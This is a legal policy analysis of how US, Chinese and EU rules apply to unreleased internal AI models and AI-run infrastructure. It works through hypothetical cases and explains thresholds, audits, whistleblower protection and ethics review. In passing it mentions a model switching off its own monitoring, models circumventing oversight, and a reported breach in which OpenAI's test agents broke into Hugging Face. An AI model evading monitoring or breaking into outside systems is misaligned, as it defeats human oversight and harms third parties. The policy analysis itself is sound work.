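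The penalty is also small. New York can charge an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the unpaid fees. The firm in Case A earns $365,000 in about an hour and a half. It would probably register anyway, because openly breaking a licensing rule would cause it other trouble, but a secretive company might accept the penalty.

Whistleblowers can reveal information that a registration form leaves out. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed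 to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

This part of SB 53 applies to any foundation model that a frontier developer works on, including those below the compute threshold. However, it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most of the 3,000 users in Case A. A programmer who noticed the model switching off its own monitoring would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report violations of the law. Since SB 53 sets no limits on what an internal model may do, the programmer might know of a danger without knowing of any violation.

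The version of Illinois's SB 315 before final passage uses the same definition of a covered employee and also lets employees report to the state's emergency management agency. New York's act has no such protection, although general employment law may help.

Illinois's audits come closest to giving the state verified information. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the act's section on frameworks, which includes the duties to manage risks from internal use and to send summaries to the state. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, and may not have a financial interest in the developer.

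The auditor checks compliance with procedures and does not have to judge whether a model is safe. If the firm in Case A had a weak framework and followed it, the firm could pass the audit. The audit would still make it harder for the firm to send the state a summary that contradicted its own tests.

One clause suggests the drafters were thinking of released models. A developer must keep the unredacted audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". The firm in Case A has deployed nothing, so it is unclear when the five years would begin.

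### The federal bills and drafts of 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the House's main bill, H.R. 9925, with five co-sponsors on 23 July 2026. It went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but measures a developer's size differently. A large frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous three years. A "very large" one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, argued in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to research and development spending would spare smaller companies.

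A spending test also suits internal models, because a company has to pay for training even if it never sells the result. The revenue floor weakens this advantage, because a laboratory with no sales would still avoid the duties of a large developer. It would have to report incidents, however, and could be fined for failing to, which it could not be under state law.

The firm in Case A would be a large developer if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years, which is likely at its scale. Its annual revenue of $2 billion would also pass the revenue test for the top tier, so its place in that tier would depend on whether it had spent $10 billion.

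The bill covers internal use in several places. Its definition of a foundation model includes one that is merely "used" in interstate or foreign commerce. A large developer's framework must explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. The bill drops the word "extensively", so even limited internal use requires a decision. The developer must also register, undergo annual audits and send the Commerce Department a summary of internal risks every three months, unless they agree on another schedule.

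The bill would require each very large developer to hire an independent, government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months. These duties would explicitly apply to internal use as well as to release. This would go further than the Illinois audit, because the verifier would assess the safeguards themselves.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. This power would be much more useful for an unreleased model than a deployment ban or a market recall.

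In other respects the bill is narrower than state law. It omits the item in the state frameworks on managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, although federal regulations could restore it. It also lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better methods made a dangerous model possible with 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

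The House bill, H.R. 9925, developed from a June 2026 discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its annual revenue exceeded $50 million, which would have excluded a laboratory without sales. H.R. 9925 removed this condition. But the draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and its list of critical safety incidents included any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. Both the draft and the bill count loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, which would make a breach like the one in July easier to report.

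The press revealed two other proposals, a Senate draft in September and a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's text would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. For an internal model, the company would hold most of the evidence that officials needed to persuade a court.

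### How pre-emption would change the scope

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. Supporters of H.R. 9925 want what Obernolte's office calls "a single, clear national standard". The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

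Each state law already lets a developer follow a designated federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's, provided the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits.

Pre-emption would change which companies have duties about internal use. A firm with $600 million in annual revenue and $700 million in AI spending over three years is a large developer under state law but would not be one under the bill. A laboratory with $100 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in spending is not a large developer under state law but would become one under the bill.

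The June draft would have prohibited state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026). A company that uses its own model to write code is using a finished tool, but if that code is used to train the next model, the company is also developing AI. The states and the companies would probably have disagreed about which description applied.

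H.R. 9925 also leaves it unclear whether whistleblowers would be protected. Trahan's office lists no section that protects them, although the June draft had one. The office's summary of the pre-emption clause doesn't mention retaliation against employees either. California could argue that its own whistleblower protection survives, but employees would then be reporting dangers under a state law whose other duties no longer applied.

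## China's rules for services offered to the public

China's main AI rules apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Some of their heaviest duties apply only if that service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The rules have no thresholds for computing power or revenue, which US frontier laws use to identify the companies they cover.

China has no single national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November. Its ministries have instead regulated one kind of service after another. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, traces these regulations from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms to the 2026 rules on chatbots that imitate human companions.

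### Article 2 of the Interim Measures

China's main rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other bodies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August.

The first paragraph of Article 2 applies the measures to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The second paragraph gives priority to any special rules on news, publishing, film and the arts. The third exempts companies, industry bodies, universities, research institutes and similar organisations that develop or use generative AI, as long as they do not offer a generative AI service to the domestic public.

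The exemption has no further conditions, so it applies regardless of how capable the model is, how many employees use it, or whether their work is essential to a product. It also covers a Chinese company that sells a chatbot only to customers in Europe, because those customers are not part of the domestic public.

The draft of April 2023 was broader and applied to anyone "developing or using" generative AI products to serve the domestic public. Han Kun's comparison of the two versions shows that the final text dropped the reference to development and added the exemption. In *平衡与发展* (2023), the same firm explained that regulators had responded to public comments. The change greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI to make their own staff more efficient. Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI* also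 linked the narrower scope to the government's wish to support the technology.

A smaller change also bears on Case A, the unreleased model that 3,000 staff use to write software. The draft listed code among the outputs of generative AI, and the final Article 2 does not. The list is open-ended, so the rules may still cover a public coding service, but the remaining outputs are things people read, watch or hear.

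The measures do not define "the public", so some cases are unclear. Suppose a company's support staff use an internal model to draft replies to customers. The customers read generated text but never use the model. The company could claim the exemption for in-house use, but a regulator could answer that the company is providing generated content to the public through its staff. The company's argument seems stronger if employees check the replies before sending them.

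### The public-opinion test

Article 17 of the Interim Measures also requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the CAC. Han Kun described these as the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products.

The phrase comes from rules on internet services that took effect in 2018. They list forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video and live streaming, among others, and add any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can move people to take part in a particular activity. A chatbot open to everyone could easily meet that last description.

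Two earlier sets of AI rules use the same test. The algorithm recommendation provisions, in force since March 2022, apply to companies that use recommendation algorithms to provide internet information services in mainland China. Han Kun's list of the algorithms they cover includes personalised feeds, search filters and "dispatch and decision-making". The provisions cover this last type only as part of an internet information service, such as a platform that assigns orders to delivery riders, so they do not cover the grid software in Case B.

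The deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, cover services that generate text, speech, music, images or virtual people. They also cover "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind such a service. A developer with no public users of its own may therefore have to file its algorithm because of a service its customer offers. The firm in Case A supplies its technology to nobody, so it is not a technical supporter.

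Regulators can enforce rules like these where a service reaches its users, such as in an app store, but an internal model never passes through one. According to Han Kun, a leading app store announced on 31 July 2023 that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, citing the licensing requirements for deep synthesis.

### Control of information and the place of individual rights

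These rules also protect individuals. The recommendation provisions prohibit unreasonable price differences based on a consumer's habits and require an option to switch off personalised recommendations. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires steps to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation or health. But the article begins with rules on content, which require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit them from generating material that incites separatism or subversion of the state.

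The filing duty indicates priorities better than the order of a list does, because officials learn about algorithms through filings. Whether a service must file depends on its influence over public opinion. An unfair pricing algorithm breaks the rules, but its unfairness alone does not trigger the filing duty. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, while privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs have played a supplementary role.

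China also has a test based on effects on people's rights, in a separate law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Article 24 lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights, and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Like its European counterpart, Article 24 can cover a tool that an employer uses only on its own staff.

### Case A under the Interim Measures

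If the firm in Case A were Chinese and ran its model in Hangzhou, Article 2 of the Interim Measures would exclude it, so the public-opinion test would not apply. The model's 3 × 10²⁶ training operations would make no difference. The exclusion is deliberate, and the text leaves almost no room for dispute, whereas lawyers can argue over whether the EU's AI Act covers such a model.

Colorado's law does not cover the model because the model makes no decision about an individual. The AI Act, read narrowly, does not cover it because the firm has not supplied it to anyone. China's Interim Measures exclude it because the public in China does not receive its output. If the firm used the model to rank staff for promotion, that could bring it under a rights-impact test and weaken the firm's claim to the European exemption, but the Interim Measures would still not apply.

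If the firm opened a free chatbot to the public in mainland China, the measures would cover that service, including, under Article 7, the data used to train its model. They would probably not cover the version that staff use for coding, even if both came from the same training run, because the measures regulate a service. In the EU, the chatbot could bring the internal version under the rules too, because the Commission would treat the two as one model.

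### Rules that apply before release

Other Chinese rules apply even when no service is offered to the public. Two sets of ethics measures apply to research, and the Cybersecurity Law applies to computer networks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guidance document from September 2025, covers AI from development onwards but has no legal force.

| Instrument | Binding? | Who is covered | What a company must do |
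|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology ethics measures (2023) | Yes, on a trial basis | Organisations whose research may pose certain ethical risks | Assess the risks and obtain an ethics committee's approval |
| AI ethics measures (2026) | Yes, on a trial basis | Organisations whose AI research or development may pose such risks | The same, under criteria written for AI |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2026) | Yes, but its AI article is addressed to the state | Operators of networks in China, and foreign parties that endanger China's cybersecurity | Protect their networks |
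| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | No | Nobody | Nothing, though it recommends human control and emergency shutdown |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), an English translation of China's 2023 measures. The measures have applied since December 2023. They cover research on people or animals, as well as research that directly involves neither but may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. AI research can fall into this last group whether or not it leads to a product.

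The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued the final AI ethics measures on 20 March 2026, with immediate effect, and announced them on 3 April. Article 2 covers AI research, technological development "and other activities" in China that may pose the kinds of risk listed in 2023, or risks to human dignity. Article 12 requires the person in charge of a covered project to apply for review, and Article 32 provides for penalties, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the measures a guideline, which may suggest that they are optional.

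China's new measures on AI ethics review refer to the 2023 rules, which require an organisation to set up an ethics committee only if its research touches an ethically sensitive field. An organisation without a committee can send a project to an outside service centre. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial translation, therefore seems too broad in stating that all companies engaged in AI development must set up a committee.

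A committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation and experts in ethics and law. Under the 2023 measures, two-thirds of the members present must agree to a decision. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. It then reviews an approved project at least once a year and can suspend or terminate it. The company appoints the committee itself, which is an obvious weakness. None of the US state frontier laws requires a company to get anyone's approval before it trains a model or uses one internally.

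In Case A, the measures could cover developing the model. It is less clear that they cover 3,000 programmers using the finished model to write ordinary software, because that is not AI research. A company could argue that the project ended when training did, so yearly reviews were no longer required.

### Case C before an ethics committee

In Case C, AI agents design and run training experiments while humans approve only the budget. If the firm did this in Beijing, the agents' work would clearly be AI research. The EU's AI Act uses the word "research" in exemptions, while the Chinese measures use it to help define what they cover.

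The measures apply only if the research is also capable of posing one of the listed risks. Under the 2023 measures, the organisation assesses this first, using a method drawn up by its own committee. The firm might conclude that experiments with training settings do not threaten anyone's health or public order. After the Hugging Face breach, that would be hard to defend for agents that can run code and reach the internet, because an attack on a hospital or a payment system could threaten both. Article 2 also sets a low bar by using the word "may". The measures therefore probably cover Case C, but the firm makes the first judgement, and officials may never see it.

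The firm would have to give the committee its research plan, algorithms, data sources and testing methods, together with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Article 15 tells the committee what to examine. Several of the criteria suit Case C well:

- whether users can control, guide and intervene in the basic operation of the system
- whether there are plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies
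- whether logs record enough about the data, algorithms and models to trace what happened at each stage

People who approve only a budget can cut off the computing power, but they have little other control. A careful committee might ask for human approval of the largest training runs, or of any experiment that changes the agents' own permissions, but the measures do not require it. They list subjects to examine and leave the committee to decide how much control is enough.

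The procedure also assumes that researchers write a plan and then carry it out. The agents could design and finish hundreds of experiments in the 30 days a committee has to decide. The firm would probably submit the whole programme as a single project, so the committee would approve a way of working without being able to examine the individual experiments. The person in charge must report any change in the risks, but in Case C there may be no human who follows the experiments closely enough to notice one.

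Some projects need a second review by outside experts. China Electronics News explains that the current list has three entries:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications able to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health

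The third entry looks closest to Case C but fits it poorly. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a lawyer could argue that a research cluster exposed to hacking is such a setting. But the reference to personal health more naturally suggests cars and medical devices. The entry also concerns developing autonomous systems, whereas the firm in Case C uses autonomous agents to develop something else.

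The second entry may be more useful. It applies the public-opinion test to research, but there the test concerns what a model can do and does not require a service. A frontier language model can write persuasive political messages even if its developer has not released it. On that reading, both the model in Case A and the next model that the agents in Case C are helping to build would need expert review. Officials might instead decide that a model without an audience cannot mobilise anyone.

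Article 26 makes this question more important for internal models. A project can skip the expert review if it is already subject to a procedure such as the filing for generative AI and that procedure includes ethical requirements. A model that never becomes a public service has no such filing, so its project can't skip the review on that basis.

The state would also learn of the project through the expert review. Private companies apply for this review to provincial authorities, which assemble at least five experts, none from the company's own committee. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months. Under the 2023 measures, the company must enter the project in a national register within 30 days of approval and report on it every year. US officials lack this kind of information about internal models. For research outside the three entries, the company registers its ethics committee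 and submits the committee's annual report but does not have to register each project.

Neither set of measures sets its own fines. The 2023 measures list violations, such as starting research without approval or going beyond what a committee approved, and refer to other laws for the penalties. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the industry ministry began a trial in May, in regions with national AI pilot zones, to find practical ways of running the reviews. It is therefore hard to predict how strictly a committee would treat a programme like Case C.

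### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law ranks highest among these instruments because the Standing Committee of the national legislature adopted its amendments. They took effect on 1 January 2026 and added Article 20, the law's first article on AI. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the article commits the state to supporting AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power. Chambers' *Key points of China's Cybersecurity Law amendments* quotes further commitments to improve ethical norms and to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. These are all tasks for the government, so Article 20 places no obligations on developers, though it gives ministries a basis for future rules.

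The law's older duties do bind companies. A "network operator" is anyone who owns or manages a network, which includes a firm that runs a model on its own servers. Operators must protect their networks against intruders, keep logs and prepare for emergencies. The firm in Case A would owe these duties, which would help keep the model's weights from being stolen but would not require the firm to find out what the model can do.

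The amendments also raised the fines for failing to protect a network. According to the Library of Congress, the maximum for ordinary operators rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) if the failure has grave consequences, such as a large data leak. Operators of critical infrastructure can be fined 10 million yuan.

Another amendment could affect foreign laboratories. The law used to hold people abroad responsible for attacks on China's critical infrastructure that had grave consequences. It now covers any activity abroad that endangers the country's cybersecurity, with sanctions possible if the consequences are grave. If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese firm, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese authorities could invoke this provision whether or not the model was on sale. It is unclear how the provision applies to an attack that nobody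 at the company intended.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

The framework deals much more directly with the risks of internal models. Two bodies under the CAC published it in September 2025, including TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the framework's governance measures cover the whole life cycle of the technology.

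Sheehan and Singer point out that an appendix puts human control first among its principles. People should keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages of an AI system, and developers should consider circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Case C, where people decide only the budget, appears to conflict with this principle. But the framework is guidance, so the firm could ignore it without breaking any law.

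The framework's influence will depend on how regulators use it. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. TC260 published a draft plan for standards four months after the first version of the framework. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

That standard could handle internal models well or badly, depending on its details. The framework grades risk by a system's level of intelligence, the nature of its application and the scale of its use. A powerful model with few users would score high on intelligence but very low on scale, if scale means the number of users.

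Concern about loss of control has continued to grow. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers also warn about. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that the government is also writing rules for AI agents, and that one aim is to keep users in charge of decisions. Such rules would help with Case C only if a company that runs agents for itself counts as a user.

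### How Chinese lawyers read the incidents of 2026

In the 2026 Huxiu article *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* ("When unreleased AI models enter the law's field of view"), Zhang Ying treats the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of European law. Zhang argues that when the AI Act's drafters tied duties to release, they assumed that a model is a finished object, although developers now improve models continuously and a model can do harm long before anyone decides to sell it.

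Zhang also warns that other victims would be less able than Hugging Face to cope with an attack. If an escaped agent disrupted a power grid or a hospital, the victims would be members of the public who could not tell where the harm came from.

In the article, Zhang predicts that legislators will create a category of "quasi-provider", a developer that owes duties during training and testing. These might include monitoring a model's reasoning, isolating test networks in two layers and reporting incidents. Zhang would also presume the developer at fault, because outsiders can rarely prove which technical decision caused the harm.

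Zhang recommends that Chinese companies adopt such controls voluntarily and presents them as a competitive advantage. The article cites no Chinese rule that requires them and does not discuss the AI ethics measures, although those had been in force for more than five months. This may be because the measures had so far had little effect on frontier developers. Zhang's main criticism of OpenAI, that a company cannot hold itself to account through its own audits, also applies to a system in which companies appoint their own ethics committees.

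Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion of the Supreme People's Court on liability for AI. Under the opinion, providers of generative AI that exists only as software are not liable for harm unless they were at fault. The official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. A company that runs autonomous agents in-house is both developer and user, so it would have difficulty shifting the blame, but someone harmed by those agents might still have to show that the company was at fault.

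### Laws and drafts up to December 2026

China may eventually regulate development more directly. At a press conference on 3 November, officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, discussed plans to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, describes planned safety standards that would cover both development and deployment. It gives no text or timetable. Without a text, it is unclear whether "development" would include a model that its developer never intends to release, or whether the new law would repeat the exemption in the Interim Measures.

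Local legislatures are also making AI laws. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine *Liaowang*, presents these laws as a trial run for national safety rules.

Two other drafts would apply whether or not a model serves the public. In October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the controls distinguish transferring a technology from giving access to it as a service. Depending on the final wording, a Chinese company might need permission to send an unreleased model to a laboratory abroad, but not to use the same model in China.

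The other draft, which the National Data Administration published on 26 November, concerns the data used to train and run AI. According to Xinhua, its twelve measures cover property rights in data, payment for data and responsibility for exchanging it safely. They could affect how the firm in Case A obtains its training data, but Xinhua's summary includes no duty to test the resulting model or to limit what it may do inside the company.

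## AI that controls power, water and other infrastructure

China's service rules, the US frontier laws and the EU's duties on general-purpose models do not cover Case B, the system that an electricity utility builds to schedule generation and switch lines for 4 million customers. The system is dangerous because it controls generation and power lines, but it produces no content for the public, and training it took far too little computing power to reach any threshold.

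A rights-impact test fits this kind of danger badly because software can harm people without making decisions about them. On the afternoon of the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed silently, so the operators did not notice that they were losing power lines. About two hours later the failures spread across the region, and around 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

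Utilities sometimes choose who goes without power. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, they disconnected whole circuits to stop the grid from collapsing, and generally tried to keep power on for those serving hospitals. The state later counted 246 deaths from the storm, most from the cold. The choice of circuits helped determine which homes had heating, but under Colorado's law or the GDPR, it would probably count as a decision about circuits rather than individuals.

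### Two systems already in use

Google has let AI run the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and picks the most efficient ones that stay within safety limits. An earlier version only recommended settings, which staff applied. In the 2018 version, the data centre's own control software checks each instruction against the operators' limits and applies it. Nobody approves individual changes, but staff can switch the AI off at any time.

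Britain's electricity system operator gives AI a smaller role. Its control room uses forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a nonprofit whose model analyzes satellite images of clouds to predict how much solar power the country will generate over the next few hours. Engineers then decide how much backup generation to keep ready. A bad forecast could still mislead them, but the model cannot switch anything on or off by itself.

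Case B acts directly, like Google's controller, but on a service that the public depends on.

### Guarding a process and running it

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists systems intended as "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, so it still applies to a utility that keeps its system in-house. Whether the system is high-risk depends mainly on the definition of a safety component.

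According to Recital 55, safety components directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A water network can still deliver water when its pressure monitor fails. The recital seems to exclude the system in Case B, because a grid cannot run for long if nothing schedules generation.

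The phrase resembles one in the EU's 2006 machinery directive, where it made more sense because the directive regulated the whole machine as well as its safety components. The maker of a saw had to show that the saw was safe, including the controls that ran it. The AI Act has no equivalent assessment for a whole electricity grid, so borrowing the phrase leaves process controls uncovered.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) narrow the category further. The recital covers systems that protect either the infrastructure or people's health and safety. But the draft requires a system to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and to perform one of six safety functions, such as detecting dangerous conditions or triggering a safe stop. It excludes systems that only optimise performance or cost.

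Physical damage to equipment is a poor test of how serious a blackout is. Protective equipment disconnects power lines to save them from damage, and in 2003 some of those disconnections helped a blackout spread. Grid equipment can survive a blackout almost intact while millions of people have no heating or running water.

*Critical Infrastructure*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act help site, lists the draft's examples. Several closely resemble a system that schedules generation and switches lines, but none is such a system.

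| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | None given |
| Warns a grid control centre of likely outages | No | It is one precaution among several and cannot act by itself |
| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
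| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to harm |

The Commission concedes that errors in the imbalance forecasts can affect grid stability and so disrupt the electricity supply, yet it finds the link to harm too indirect. It also excludes a traffic analytics platform partly because "traffic systems can function without it". Under Recital 55, a safety component is partly defined by being dispensable, so that is an odd reason to exclude the platform.

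The traffic lights are the best precedent for covering Case B. Software that changes the lights manages traffic as well as protecting the people in it, and software that switches power lines does much the same for a grid. The utility would instead compare its system to the demand forecast and point out that separate relays protect its equipment. The Commission would probably give the relays some weight, because the draft tells readers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.

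### The amendment of July 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, offers a stronger argument for coverage. Under its new definition, a component can qualify if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers people or property. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as automation and performance optimisation, which is how the utility would describe its scheduler. But under Article 6(1b), a system still counts if its failure "would endanger health and safety".

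The European Commission already accepts this reasoning for products. Its *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of an AI system that times a lift's doors. The manufacturer may only want the lift to run efficiently, but the system is a safety component because the doors could injure someone if it failed.

The Commission treats the lift system as a safety component whatever the manufacturer's aim, even though Article 6 requires products to be "intended" as safety components. Annex III uses almost identical words for infrastructure, so the utility would have a weak objection if it said its system was not intended for safety. It could better object that a blackout harms people only indirectly, through a cold house or a failed ventilator. But Recital 55 gives danger to life and health "at large scale" as a reason for regulating infrastructure, and with electricity that danger comes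 largely from losing the supply.

Case B is probably high-risk under the Act's text but probably not under the Commission's draft, because the draft's infrastructure chapter covers only the six safety functions and leaves out the part of the definition about failure. The final guidelines, due by the end of 2026, could remove the conflict. If they do not, a court would have to resolve it, and the Act's articles outrank both the guidelines and the recital.

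### Which operators, and from when

The draft adds that a system is high-risk only if an EU country has designated its operator as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on essential services. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this "a narrow gateway" and notes that the same system is not high-risk if its operator lacks that designation. A utility with 4 million customers would probably be designated, but a small water company might not be, even though an error in its chlorine dosing could poison a town.

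Annex III also excludes AI used as a safety component in nuclear energy production, because the EU regulates nuclear safety separately. It may still cover the purely electrical parts of a nuclear plant. Software used solely for cybersecurity is excluded too, even if it protects a grid's network.

A system already in service when the high-risk duties start in December 2027 stays exempt until its operator significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The utility in Case B could therefore avoid the duties for years by putting its system into service before December 2027. A grid model needs regular retraining as demand and generation change, but it is unclear whether retraining on new data would count as a significant design change.

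The duties would suit this case well if they applied. The utility would have to manage the system's risks, keep logs, let people oversee and stop it, and test its accuracy and resistance to attack. National authorities would supervise compliance, even for a grid controller that an AI company had built on its own general-purpose model, because the July amendment keeps infrastructure systems out of the AI Office's exclusive control.

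Reporting would be less reliable, because an infrastructure disruption counts as a serious incident only if it is irreversible, and a utility can usually restore power within days. A blackout that killed someone or seriously harmed their health would still count.

### Where the Act's rights tools stop

The Act's right to an explanation and its fundamental rights assessment do not apply to infrastructure systems, even high-risk ones. People lose little from the Article 86 exception to the right to an explanation, because the system in Case B makes no decisions about individuals.

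The exception in Article 27, on assessments, is harder to justify. The article applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, such as electricity utilities. The assessment concerns "categories of natural persons and groups", so it does not require a decision about any particular person. A utility would have to identify who was most at risk from a switching error, such as people who depend on medical equipment at home, and explain what it would do for them if the error happened.

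Resilience law fills only part of this gap, though legislators may have thought it was enough. A utility can thoroughly assess threats to its network without considering which customers a blackout would hurt most.

### European laws on the operator

Many infrastructure laws apply to a facility or its operator, whatever technology runs the facility. In the EU, the most important are the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and NIS2, a cybersecurity directive. Both bind companies through national laws.

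EU countries had until July 2026 to identify their critical entities. Each designated operator must assess threats to its service, including accidents and natural hazards, and take measures to withstand them. It must also notify the authorities within 24 hours of an incident that significantly disrupts the service. The directive leaves cybersecurity to NIS2, so most questions about software fall under that law.

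NIS2 covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water, transport and digital infrastructure, and any critical entity whatever its size. They must manage risks to their networks, including those from suppliers, and plan how to keep the service running. After a significant incident, they must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Any event that compromises the availability of a service provided through computer networks can qualify as an incident, even if it isn't an attack, so a blackout that began with an AI error would arguably count.

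Both laws cover the utility in Case B whether or not its model counts as a safety component. But neither requires the utility to test how the model behaves in unusual conditions, or to keep a person in charge of switching. A careful utility might infer those duties from the general requirement to manage risk, but firewalls, backups and a recovery plan could be enough to satisfy auditors.

### US reliability standards

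The 2003 blackout led the US Congress to make electric reliability standards mandatory in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the standards, and federal regulators approve and can enforce them. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

The scope of NERC's cybersecurity standards suits Case B much better than any rights-impact test. The standards cover computer equipment if its loss, failure or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes, regardless of whether the equipment uses AI, whether anyone sells it, or whether it makes decisions about people. A wrong switching command can take effect at once, so the part of the system that switches lines is clearly covered. The part that schedules tomorrow's generation might not be, if it runs on separate equipment and its mistakes take hours to matter.

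Other standards require the utility to keep the grid able to withstand the sudden loss of a major line or power station, and to staff certain control-room positions with certified operators. For the most important control centres, it must also test many software changes before using them. These rules would make it difficult for the utility to leave Case B entirely unattended, but they do not require the certified operator to approve each switching command.

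Federal reliability law also excludes local distribution, the lower-voltage lines that carry power to homes. If the system in Case B switched only those lines, the state's utility regulator would be responsible, and state requirements vary widely.

### Montana's law on AI-controlled infrastructure

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limits the government's power to restrict private computing, but one section applies when a "critical artificial intelligence system" wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility. The organisation using the system must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

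It has to do this only "after deploying the system", and the act sets no deadline or penalty. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply, so the utility in Case B might be able to rely on one it already had.

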